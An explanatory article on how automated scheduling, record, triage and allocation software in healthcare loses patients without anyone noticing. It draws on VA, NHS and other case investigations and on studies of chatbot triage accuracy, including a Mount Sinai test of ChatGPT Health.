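# Over-automation in healthcare: how patients are lost when no person checks the system

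## What does it mean for automation to lose a patient?

Over-automation in healthcare means removing a human check from a step in care, so that the software's errors there go uncaught. Hospitals, insurers and public bodies use software to sort patients by urgency, book and track appointments, warn clinicians about patients who are getting worse, and decide which treatments or hours of care to pay for. Some of this software relies on machine learning, but much of it follows simple rules written years ago. When the software makes an error and nobody can notice it, a patient can go untreated even though no one decided to withhold treatment.

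In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has seen blood in her urine. The doctor uses an electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' notes and carries orders, referrals and appointments. It suggests a referral for possible bladder cancer, and the doctor accepts. The hospital's triage software grades the referral as urgent, and her insurer's software approves the scan. Scheduling software then texts an appointment date to a phone number she gave up two years ago. After fourteen days without a reply, it closes the referral with the code "patient did not respond". No one notices, because the doctor's screen shows the referral as sent, another patient has filled the clinic slot, and the woman assumes the hospital is busy.

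Health services call such a patient lost to follow-up. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety incidents in the English health service, used the term for both a patient who does not return for planned appointments and one who "is no longer being tracked in the healthcare system when they should be". The term therefore covers two quite different events, only the first of which is the patient's doing. In the invented case, the closing code wrongly attributes the hospital's failure to the woman.

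### Four kinds of system

Her referral passed through four kinds of software, and a lost patient looks different in each.

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. A patient lost at triage is still in a queue, but too far back or in the wrong one. Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, collected 95 safety incidents from British telephone and online care, altering the details to protect the people involved. In one of them, a woman 28 weeks pregnant rang the NHS 111 advice line because she was leaking what she thought was urine. The call handler took her through the questions for urinary problems, and the call appeared on the screen as properly completed. Her waters had broken, but the next clinician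 did not realise it either, and the chance to give early steroids for the premature baby passed.

Scheduling and routing software moves referrals, orders, results and appointments from one person to the next. When this software loses a patient, the patient may not be in any queue, as happened with thousands of orders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Decision support systems give clinicians a score, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. A patient can be lost to such a system while in a bed in full view of the staff, receiving only ordinary attention because no alert prompted more.

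Allocation software determines funding or coverage, such as whether an insurer pays for a scan or how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. Here the patient usually knows that something has gone wrong, and a visiting nurse may know too, but neither can change the result. That requires either an override, which lets a person replace the system's decision with their own, or escalation, which passes the case to a person with the authority and time to act on it. Without one of these, the people who could correct the error don't see it.

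### Why a missed patient generates no task

If the scheduling software had booked the woman into a children's clinic, a clerk there would have called someone that morning. A person who sees a wrong answer has a fair chance of correcting it. A silent failure is an error that produces no alert, so the step looks complete to the people who rely on it.

Every system that flags some patients and not others has the same asymmetry. In an invented example, a hospital runs a deterioration alert on 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom are deteriorating.

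| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 850 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 140, or about 29 percent. Each of the 100 false alarms sends a nurse to a patient without the condition, so the nurse discovers the error during routine work and will probably complain about it. The system sends nobody to the 10 missed patients, who are among the 860 people without a flag. A nurse checking that group at random would have to see 86 people, on average, for each missed case.

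A hospital that examines only its alerts can calculate the software's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. To calculate sensitivity, someone must also follow up the patients the software did not flag.

Missing content is hard to spot even for a reader who is looking for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could detect facts that researchers had deliberately left out of clinical notes. The best set-ups caught 25 to 37 percent of the omissions. In a comparable test, physicians reviewing notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third. Planted omissions are tidier than real ones, so the exact rates will not apply to a working clinic. But the physicians faced a familiar difficulty, because nothing in the notes pointed to the gaps.

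HSIB investigated the case of a three-year-old whose doctors wanted an urgent MRI scan, under general anaesthetic, to rule out cancer. The family's first language was Romanian, but the fasting instructions were in English, and the child arrived having eaten. Ward staff cancelled the scan. The booking team emailed the consultant's secretary to ask whether it was still urgent, and waited 11 weeks for a reply before rebooking. The hospital's previous booking system had let staff add notes to a cancelled appointment. The new one, which booking staff had no say in introducing, did not, so the unanswered question was recorded only in one email and otherwise depended on a few people remembering it. After two weeks, an oncology secretary noticed that nobody had rebooked the scan and followed up, without result. The scan eventually found cancer, and the child later died, although HSIB reported no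 suggestion that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

HSIB also searched one year of a national database of serious incidents and found 34 treatment delays whose reports contained the phrase "lost to follow". All 34 came from failures to track patients rather than a shortage of scanning capacity. The true number is probably much higher, because a case enters such a database only after somebody notices that the patient was lost.

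Even without a computer, a clinic can make sure that a missed appointment prompts staff to follow up. *Using Positive Deviance to Enhance HIV Care Retention in South Africa* reports that in the HIV clinics that kept most of their patients in care, staff pull the paper folders of everyone due the next day. The leader of one clinic said that the folders stay in a pile, and if a patient has not come within three days, a counsellor takes the folder and phones the patient.

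### What receptionists, nurses and schedulers were doing

Much of the work of catching lost patients has never been anyone's official job. *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant, Checkland and colleagues, 2017) examines how eight general practices in Scotland and England handled test results, based on 1,787 hours of observation. Staff at every practice described the formal routine in nearly the same words: a result arrives, a receptionist sends it to a clinician, the clinician reviews it, and a receptionist does what the clinician asks. Five practices had no written protocol, and the other three had brief technical instructions that experienced staff rarely opened.

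In practice, receptionists did much more than the four steps in the formal routine, and software specified from that routine would have left the extra work out. One receptionist saw that a doctor had 208 documents waiting and was away for two days, so she sent that morning's results to other doctors. In the larger practices, which handled 80 to 100 results a day, receptionists numbered each paper result and wrote it in a log book before scanning it, to account for every one. In a poor district, they telephoned patients because many could not read a letter or would not act on it. Elsewhere, a receptionist who had reached a man at work also posted him a reminder, guessing that he might forget.

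Payne and colleagues watched a receptionist working through administrative requests that patients had sent by text message. In one, a patient with a mental health condition asked to renew a sick note and mentioned feeling suicidal. The receptionist moved the request to the urgent call-back list. A rule that sorted messages by type would have filed it correctly as a sick-note request. The receptionist also had the doctors' support. After an argument about whether support staff were marking too many cases as urgent, the doctors had told them to mark a case as urgent whenever they were in doubt.

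Nurses do similar work in hospitals. *Care trajectory management* draws on an ethnographic study of 40 hospital nurses and calls this "organising work", the coordination of a patient's care across departments. Doctors also do it when nobody else does. In a hospital described in *Evolution of a Project to Improve Inpatient-to-Outpatient Dermatology Care Transitions*, trainee dermatologists kept their own lists of discharged patients and repeatedly checked the EHR because they rarely learned whether anyone had booked the follow-up. Digital systems do not necessarily reduce this work. *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience*, a 2026 review, describes nurses reconciling information between platforms and making up for systems that do not exchange data.

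Human intermediaries are not always reliable either. Another incident in Payne and colleagues' collection began when a woman in her 70s rang her surgery because she was suddenly short of breath. The receptionist promised an emergency call-back, but a patient in the waiting room distracted her and she never put the caller on the doctor's list, as a computer would have done. The woman died at home that afternoon. *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (Ban, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 British studies and found that receptionists were deciding who should be seen first, usually without structured support and often anxiously. Patients were reluctant to tell them their symptoms, and some believed that receptionists hid free appointments to protect the doctors. The review also reports a concern that automated symptom checkers will lose contextual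 information about patients. The concerns about receptionists and about software both seem right, since software applies its rule every time but a receptionist sometimes sees that the rule does not fit.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or over the loop. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on flagged or sampled cases. A human over the loop sets the system's rules and limits and reviews its overall performance, but doesn't handle individual cases.

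Usage varies, particularly for "over the loop." *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of Singapore's first official guidance, describes humans over the loop as able to adjust parameters while keeping partial control. When the PDPC, Singapore's data protection commission, issued a second edition of the guidance in 2020, it clarified that the role was supervisory. DPEX Network's *Part I*, an article on AI oversight, uses "on" for people who watch exceptions and "over" for those who govern the whole system. This distinction matters in healthcare because people in the two roles catch different errors.

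In the invented case, a clerk in the loop would confirm every closure and might try the woman's landline. A clerk on the loop would see only closures that the software flagged as odd, or perhaps one in twenty picked at random. A manager over the loop might notice that closures for "no response" had doubled since spring, but would not see her name. DPEX Network writes that "a human cannot supervise what they cannot see," and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases depends on the software to flag its own mistakes.

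### Three older accounts of the problem

Psychologists described most of these problems well before hospitals bought the software. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, including monitoring. Yet experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. An alarm must therefore monitor the system, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm is not working. Operators also lose skills they do not use, so whoever has to take over in an emergency is out of practice. If the computer has the job because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking it has no good standard for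 judging those decisions.

Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A scheduling rule that closes unanswered referrals hides the failure instead. Healthcare may get even less warning than a power station, where an operator watches one process that eventually shakes or overheats. A booking office handles thousands of separate cases, and losing one leaves the rest running normally.

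*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. The paper claims that people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from programmers, so it gives a reason to test whether clinical reviewers do the same but doesn't establish that they do.

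Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much. It includes what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. Researchers have since measured this bias in clinicians. Disuse is neglecting automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley traced many of those alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. If the alert in the table were moved to a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating instead of 50, with its accuracy otherwise unchanged, it would produce 8 true alarms and about 104 false ones. Its positive predictive value would drop from 29 percent to 7. Staff would start to ignore it, or a manager would raise the threshold, which would silence some of the true alarms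 as well.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" defines abuse as automating a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it, so that their role becomes a by-product of the machine. Over-automation in healthcare is mostly abuse in this sense. A clerk, for example, is left with whatever tasks the new system doesn't do.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, described the accident model best known in hospitals. An organisation protects people from hazards with layers of defence, including people, procedures and engineered safeguards such as alarms. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and harm usually occurs only when the holes in many layers line up. Reason distinguished active failures, the slips of people in direct contact with the patient or system, from latent conditions, which designers and managers build in and can lie dormant for years.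 The fourteen-day rule is a latent condition. Whoever wrote it may have had a sensible reason, such as clearing obsolete entries from a waiting list.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the metaphor as one in which holes open and close at random and align by chance. That randomness doesn't describe software well, because a rule has the same hole every day and misses everyone with an outdated phone number. Reason's own account fits software better, since he also points out that mishaps tend to recur in patterns, regardless of who is on duty.

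Automation often removes people who served as a safeguard. Drawing on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, Reason counted people's adjustments to changing events among a system's most important safeguards, but noted that "successful outcomes rarely call attention to themselves". A manager deciding whether a practice still needs its senior receptionist can count the letters she scans and the calls she answers, but not the patients who had their appointments because she noticed a problem, since nobody recorded those cases.

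## How do scheduling and record systems lose patients without anyone noticing?

Failures, once found, are better documented than rescues, and the most detailed record of failures comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to run a new electronic health record (EHR) built by Cerner, a company that Oracle bought in 2022. VA intended it to replace a system in use since the 1980s.

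### Orders in a queue that nobody could see

Doctors ordering care in the VA's new EHR had to pick a location from a drop-down menu. Each type of order worked only with locations that Cerner had linked to it in advance, but the menu listed every location. When a doctor picked an unlinked one, the software accepted the order and displayed it as successful. It then sent the order to a holding list called the "unknown queue", and the clinic that should have provided the care received nothing. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), an inspection by the VA's Office of Inspector General, counted more than 11,000 orders sent to the queue between October 2020 and June 2021.

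The old EHR alerted the doctor to an invalid order and would not accept a signature until the order was valid. This was a nuisance, but the doctor was the one person who could fix the mistake in seconds. With the new EHR, the doctor did not notice the mistake, and the patient was left waiting for a call.

Staff discovered the problem quickly because some patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported the missing orders to Cerner, whose service desk found more than 2,000 the next day. Hospital staff still could not open the queue themselves, so a Cerner employee sent them a daily list, and they cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. VA could not produce its own list until March 2022. Cerner's customers had been discussing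 problems with the queue on a user forum since at least 2014, but VA OIG found no evidence that the company gave VA usable information about them before the switch.

In a review that began in June 2021, VA clinicians assessed 1,286 orders and classified 149 adverse events, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist saw a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The psychiatrist ordered another visit in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a suicide plan and was admitted to a psychiatric unit.

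VA's "minor" category means no injury, no extended hospital stay and no increase in the level of care, so almost two-thirds of the adverse events were delays without recorded injury. The category still seems to understate the harm in some cases. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment at a pharmacist's clinic. Shortly before the appointment, a new doctor found the diabetes still uncontrolled and diagnosed kidney disease resulting from it. VA counted this as minor harm. Nobody can say whether an appointment in the spring of 2021 would have protected the patient's kidneys.

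About 12 percent of the reviewed orders led to an adverse event, but applying that rate to all 11,000 would be a mistake. The total counts orders rather than patients (one patient had 29), and 8,531 of the orders were for radiology, mostly plain X-rays, whose status VA disputes.

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but disputed much of the rest of their report. He argued that Cerner had designed the queue as a failsafe to catch faulty orders, and that orders go unfilled mainly because people enter data incorrectly. He said the radiology orders should not be counted because they came from walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. He attributed the remaining 2,512 orders to a six-week period when staff did not manage the backlog and Cerner did not remind them to. He also reported that hospital leaders in the region, now that they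 knew about the queue, wanted to keep it.

The inspectors replied that radiology staff had to work through each order to find out what the patient needed. They rejected human error as the explanation because the software had accepted the doctors' signatures and shown the orders as complete. Remy has a point about the X-rays, since a patient who walked in and had the X-ray lost nothing, so the number of people who missed care is probably well below 11,000. He is also right that a list of undeliverable orders is better than no list. But the list works as a failsafe only if somebody checks it, and for most of that period the people who needed to check it could not open it.

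VA and the inspectors disagreed about how many orders were still stuck. On 23 June 2022 a VA executive told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run the report that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centres. Remy's letter gave 28 as the May average for Spokane alone, and 5 as Spokane's count on the day of the meeting, which probably explains the gap. Spokane, the first hospital affected, had learned to clear its queue, but the others had not. A month later VA's deputy inspector general told a congressional subcommittee that Oracle Cerner's leaders had just confirmed that the software needed further changes (Case, 2022, *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*).

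### A missed appointment that prompted no calls

When a VA patient misses an appointment, a scheduler marks it as a "no show". In the new electronic health record system, this should place the patient on a rescheduling list, which prompts staff to start calling. For mental health appointments, VA required three phone calls on separate days and a letter.

VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a patient in their twenties at the VA Central Ohio Healthcare System in Columbus who had a history of severe depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use. In spring 2022, after more than ten months without contact, the patient asked to restart care. They saw a psychologist but missed the next appointment. The psychologist and an assistant each left a voicemail that day, and the assistant mailed a letter and recorded the no-show. The appointment never reached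 the rescheduling list, so nothing prompted staff to make the remaining calls. About a month later, after the patient had also missed a primary care visit, another assistant called once more and sent another letter. The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose about seven weeks after the missed psychology appointment.

Eight days after the death, an administrative officer who did not know about it reported to Oracle that no-show patients were not appearing on any list. Eight weeks later, the hospital received the names of the affected patients and began to review them. Its records did not show the death until the eightieth day, when a funeral home reported it.

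The inspectors concluded that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's relapse and death. They also found several failures unrelated to software. The nurse practitioner who took the patient back into care did not ask why the patient wanted to restart medication or take a full psychiatric history. The psychologist, who was not yet licensed and worked under supervision, did not thoroughly evaluate the patient's severe depression, and the supervisor did not notice. A year earlier, staff had removed the patient's high-risk flag and then failed to send the monthly notes that VA mails to such patients for at least a year after the flag is removed.

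It is also uncertain whether two more calls would have reached the patient. In 2021 staff had repeatedly found the voicemail box full, and the patient had changed numbers. The scheduling fault removed one of several chances, and the clinicians had already missed others.

The same inspection found a policy change that affects many more people. In May 2022, after this patient's missed appointment, VA cut the required number of contact attempts to two, but only at hospitals using the new EHR. The official responsible explained that the software did not readily track attempts for a particular appointment, and that VA had reduced the requirement to "make this workable". Nobody had discussed the change with VA's mental health leaders. Another official admitted that the original three calls had been an arbitrary number, but the change still meant that a veteran in Columbus was due fewer calls than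 one in Cincinnati because of a software limitation.

A third VA list failed in a similar way. When a doctor goes on leave, a scheduler blocks out the dates, and the software moves any existing appointments to a "displaced appointment queue" for rebooking. In VA OIG's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024), schedulers reported that some appointments never arrived in the queue and others vanished from it. Staff at four of the five hospitals then using the software filed 28 trouble tickets about this between July 2021 and August 2023. According to one ticket, almost 200 appointments for a single doctor had disappeared on an earlier occasion. Some veterans turned up for appointments that schedulers didn't know they needed to rebook.

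VA's project office said the queue was only a safety net, and that no appointments would enter it if schedulers rebooked patients before blocking the dates. The inspectors replied that schedulers will sometimes forget or fail to reach a patient, and that the queue has to catch those cases. The inspectors could not say how many patients the fault had affected, because VA had no data on appointments that should have entered the queue but didn't. At some hospitals, schedulers took screenshots of the affected appointments before blocking the dates, a precaution much like the log books in which Scottish and English receptionists numbered their paper results.

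### Rules that treat silence as an answer

The fourteen-day rule in the invented case resembles a real one at Darent Valley Hospital in Kent, part of Dartford and Gravesham NHS Trust. The trust's software automatically discharged patients who had gone six months without another appointment. According to HSJ (2023), a trade journal for NHS managers, the feature is common in such systems and exists to close outdated entries. Before the pandemic, patients rarely waited six months for a follow-up, so a gap that long was a fair sign that the hospital had finished with them. Then waiting times rose sharply, and the software began discharging patients who still needed follow-ups that the hospital could not offer in time. As the delays grew, the software removed more patients from the list, so the list understated the hospital's backlog.

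The haematology department raised the problem first, after finding that 1,211 of its own patients were affected. The trust then examined more than 31,000 cases. When HSJ reported on the review, the trust had found no evidence of harm, but it had recalled some people for examination or tests and still had a small number to see. BBC News' *Darent Valley Hospital removed 31,000 patients from IT system in error* reported that the trust had finished the review and concluded that no patient had come to harm. The trust was judging its own mistake, though it may well be correct, because many follow-up appointments are routine checks. However, the rule could not distinguish routine checks from urgent ones.

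A similar but much larger exercise is now under way in England. NHS England, which runs the health service there, is trying to clear general practitioners' (GPs') lists of "ghost patients", people who have moved away or left the country but remain registered. Pye (2026) reports in *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors* that the exercise has removed nearly 830,000 people from practices' lists since November 2025.

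Doyle (2026), NHS England's director for primary care, described in a letter to GP representatives how an algorithm identifies patients who may have left the country. It starts with adults whose national demographic record has shown no activity for 18 months. It then selects those most likely to have left, using factors such as a university email address, a visitor or migrant registration and the age at which the person received an NHS number. A further filter takes anyone with recent hospital visits, prescriptions or laboratory tests off the list. The filter does not check for GP consultations or home visits, because NHS England has no legal access to those records for this purpose. A patient who has been seeing their GP about low mood, but has had no recent prescriptions, tests or hospital visits, could therefore be mistaken for someone who has emigrated.

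Doyle acknowledged that a small number of false positives will occur and pointed to the safeguards. NHS England tries to contact the patient first, and the practice can then stop the removal by giving a reason. NHS England's *General practice patient list validation* adds that the process takes more than five months, that nobody is removed over a single unanswered message, and that anyone removed by mistake can re-register quickly. These are real protections, and Dartford's patients had nothing like them. But if the practice does not respond, the removal goes ahead automatically. The GP magazine Pulse reports that since October 2025 practices have had three months to object instead of six.

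The dispute is hard to settle from outside. *Survey of Practices Affected by the National Patient List Validation Exercise* (Janjua, 2026) found widespread concern among 300 practices, but practices lose funding for each patient removed, and the survey did not measure an error rate. Doyle's letter doesn't give one either. If the algorithm and the safeguards together were wrong about one person in a hundred, about 8,300 people would have lost their GP while still living at the same address. They would also lose their invitations to cancer screening, which go only to people registered with a GP.

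### Registrations that nobody finished

In March 2025, public health minister Dalton (2025) told Parliament that around 5,261 people in England had not received invitations to routine screening for bowel, breast or cervical cancer, or for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The cause dated to 2008.

North East London ICB's *Action Required* (2025), a local health board's copy of NHS England's letter to practices, explains how a patient's registration can be left unfinished. When someone joins a new practice, staff look them up in a national database, which logs the registration as "in-flight". The practice then sends a second message to a separate registration system, which may approve the registration automatically. Otherwise, a back-office service, Primary Care Support England, processes it and may return it with a reason for rejection. If the practice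 never sends the second message or never responds to a rejection, the registration stays in-flight indefinitely.

Most NHS programmes treat patients as registered after the first step of registration, but the screening systems accept only approved registrations. Patients without that approval could see their doctor and use other services as normal, so neither they nor the receptionist had any reason to suspect a problem. For 16 years, these patients received no screening invitations.

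No practice spotted the error, partly because the 5,261 patients were spread across 2,253 practices. With an average of between two and three patients each, hardly any practice had a pattern to notice. In the summer of 2024, a few people told NHS England they had never received an invitation, and its investigators had traced the fault by late December. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) confirms that nobody had told the affected patients about the error.

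Up to 10 of those affected had received a diagnosis of a relevant cancer, and around 10 may have died of one. These figures don't show how many deaths screening would have prevented, because many people ignore their invitations and screening misses some cancers. According to Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025), it is unclear whether screening could have prevented any of the deaths. NHS England had not yet carried out its clinical review when Dalton spoke.

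No organisation wanted to take responsibility for the failure. In its letter, NHS England made practices responsible for completing registrations. Pulse's *Thousands of patients not invited to cancer screenings* quotes Capita, the company behind Primary Care Support England, as saying that the service was "not responsible". The British Medical Association's GP committee promised to help fix the immediate problem but wanted "a more robust solution" in the long term. The practices did leave forms unfinished, but any office that handles thousands of forms will leave a few incomplete, so a national process that relies on every form needs someone to follow up on the unfinished ones. NHS England has since introduced monitoring and now adds people with incomplete registrations to the screening systems itself.

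### Letters waiting for a second signature

A human approval step can lose patients too. At Newcastle Hospitals, in northern England, a letter drafted by one member of staff needed a second clinician's sign-off before it could be sent. If the clinician did not complete the sign-off correctly, the letter stayed in a consultant's document folder. The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters* describes a backlog of 24,000 documents dating back to 2018. Most were letters from specialist clinics setting out what should happen after a patient went home, and others contained scan and blood test results.

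This check had a human in the loop in the strict sense. It protected patients from wrong letters but not from missing ones, because a GP cannot complain about a letter they don't know exists.

Staff had raised concerns about delayed letters around the time of a routine inspection by the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, and a check of consultants' accounts then uncovered the backlog. The trust said that the 24,000 included some internal documents and amounted to less than 0.3 percent of its contacts with patients. It promised to deal immediately with the 6,000 letters from the previous year and asked staff to record any harm they found. Nobody had yet established whether any patients had been harmed. The trust blamed its computer systems, and a hospital source told the BBC that consultants had complained for years about slow and awkward record software. The software may be why sign-offs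 went wrong so often, but a faster program that used the same folder would still have left some letters unsent.

Letters can stall even when no one has to approve them. Digital Health also mentions an IT upgrade at Kent Community Health NHS Foundation Trust that delayed more than 9,000 letters to GPs by up to three weeks. Of those letters, 900 were about urgent follow-ups.

### A letter the family could not read

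The three-year-old whose MRI scan went unbooked for 11 weeks had eaten before the first appointment because the fasting instructions were in English. *Clinical investigation booking systems failures*, by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB, formerly HSIB), shows that the hospital's software could do little with information the hospital already had. Somebody had written on the paper referral form that the family needed a Romanian interpreter. Staff could note a patient's language in the booking software, but it printed letters only in English. When the booking team finally rearranged the scan, the software produced the same English letter, and the child again arrived having eaten. The hospital cancelled again and carried out the scan the next day.

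Before both appointments, staff had tried to phone and email the parents, also in English. Booking clerks sometimes used an online translator to text families, but this was unofficial and happened only if someone answered the phone and the clerk realised that they did not speak English. These parents did not pick up, so the clerks had no cue to translate. The trust's chief clinical information officer told investigators that translating letters was impractical because local people spoke so many languages. NHS England's standards required it only for people with a disability. In the 2021 census, about 880,000 people in England and Wales could not speak English well and another 161,000 could not speak it at all.

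The child was also not on any list that might have revealed the unbooked scan. The cancer team tracked its patients on a spreadsheet and a whiteboard, but only those with a confirmed diagnosis. Doctors had ordered this scan to rule out cancer, so the child stayed under another consultant, whose department had no tracking system.

### What the cases share

| Case | Scale | Who noticed | Harm established |
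|---|---|---|---|
| VA unknown queue | Over 11,000 orders | Patients, then a technician | 149 adverse events, 2 of them major |
| VA no-show list, Columbus | One death examined | An administrative officer | May have contributed to the death |
| Dartford closing rule | 31,000 patients | Haematology department | None, by the trust's own review |
| Screening invitations | 5,261 people | People who had not been invited | Unknown when disclosed |
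| Newcastle letters | 24,000 documents | Hospital staff | Unknown when disclosed |
| English-only letters | One child | A secretary in another team | No sign that the delay changed the outcome |

Patients or staff, not automatic checks, found each of these failures, and the speed of discovery seems to have depended on whether anyone was expecting to be contacted. A veteran whose doctor has just ordered a scan expects a call that week, and the unknown queue was discovered in four days. Hardly anyone knows which month a screening invitation is due, and the screening fault lasted 16 years. Patients who do not know what should happen next, or who find it hard to ring and complain, cannot be relied on to report a fault, and they are often the people a delay would harm most.

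Much of this software worked as its designers intended. VA OIG concluded that the unknown queue "functions as intended", and Dartford's rule closed old entries as specified. Only the Columbus no-show list and the displaced appointment queue were ordinary software defects. A hospital that tests new software against its specification would find those two problems but miss the others. To catch them, it would also have to check what happens to a patient when somebody picks the wrong menu item, forgets a form or goes on holiday.

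In nearly every case, each person had also finished their own part as far as they could see. The doctor had signed the order, the assistant had marked the no-show and the receptionist had registered the patient. But none of them got confirmation that the next person had received the work. HSSIB's *failing to communicate challenges with electronic communication systems* describes the same gap between hospitals and GPs. One discharge letter told both the hospital and the GP to arrange a follow-up, and there was no system to show that an intended appointment had not been made. Some GPs told the investigators that they could find out only by ringing the hospital or hearing from the patient. Closed-loop tracking addresses this gap by keeping an order or referral open until someone confirms that the care took place.

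These cases cannot show how often such software loses patients, because they include only the failures that somebody found. Manual booking loses patients too. The harm figures also cannot be compared with each other, because VA's clinicians reviewed orders one by one and published their definitions of harm, while Dartford announced only a conclusion.

Fixing these problems has taken far longer than finding them. VA paused the rollout of its new EHR in October 2022, and in April 2023 it put further sites on hold until the software worked properly at the first five. The one exception was a hospital near Chicago, shared with the Department of Defense, which switched in March 2024. VA's project office scheduled updates for February and April 2024 to fix the displaced appointment queue. According to the public record of VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record*, the inspectors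 accepted VA's monitoring of the scheduling software in April 2025. They did not close their recommendation on contact attempts after missed mental health appointments until May 2026, four years after VA had lowered the number of attempts to suit the software.

In England the problem is still under investigation. In October 2026, HSSIB warned in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* of the risk to patients who "disappear" from, or "drop off", the worklists in the NHS's national electronic referral service.

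## How often do automated triage tools underrate an emergency?

Triage software can lose patients before they reach a worklist, by advising someone with an emergency to wait. Published estimates of how often this happens range from 8 percent of serious cases to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in which cases the researchers chose and how they let the software answer.

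### How symptoms become an urgency level

Patients use some triage tools alone, before any clinician knows they are ill. On Symptomate, a free website from Infermedica, users can fill in a structured questionnaire or chat with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The site collects their age, sex, symptoms and risk factors, then assigns one of five triage levels, from self-care to an ambulance. Many older symptom checkers follow a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer determines the triage level.

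A general chatbot has no fixed list of urgency levels, so the reader has to work out from its reply how urgent the problem is. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reproduces ChatGPT's answer to a user who felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, and ended with the questions that would have shown which advice applied.

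In an emergency department, a nurse usually assigns the level, using a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. These scales draw on information such as the patient's complaint, vital signs and likely need for tests or treatment. Software can advise the nurse as well. Its developers train a model on past visits to estimate the chance that a patient will, say, need intensive care, and the hospital sets a threshold above which the software recommends faster care. (The scores that hospitals use to spot deterioration on the wards work in much the same way.)

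In a hospital, a nurse can disagree with the software, and somebody may notice a patient getting worse in the waiting room. When a person stays at home on a chatbot's advice, no hospital staff are expecting them.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 short written cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

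The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses, all from a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. They varied the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the message included a misleading comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

Three doctors had set the right answers from clinical guidelines, on a four-level scale. For half the vignettes they settled on a single level, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The widely reported results come only from the single-answer half:

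| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

The 35 and 48 percent figures are therefore accuracy rates, although some summaries present them as error rates. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives them as the levels at which the tool was "most error-prone", while Pulse correctly reported that the tool recognised non-urgent cases only 35 percent of the time. The confusion is understandable because the paper's abstract gives both numbers straight after the words "most dangerous failures".

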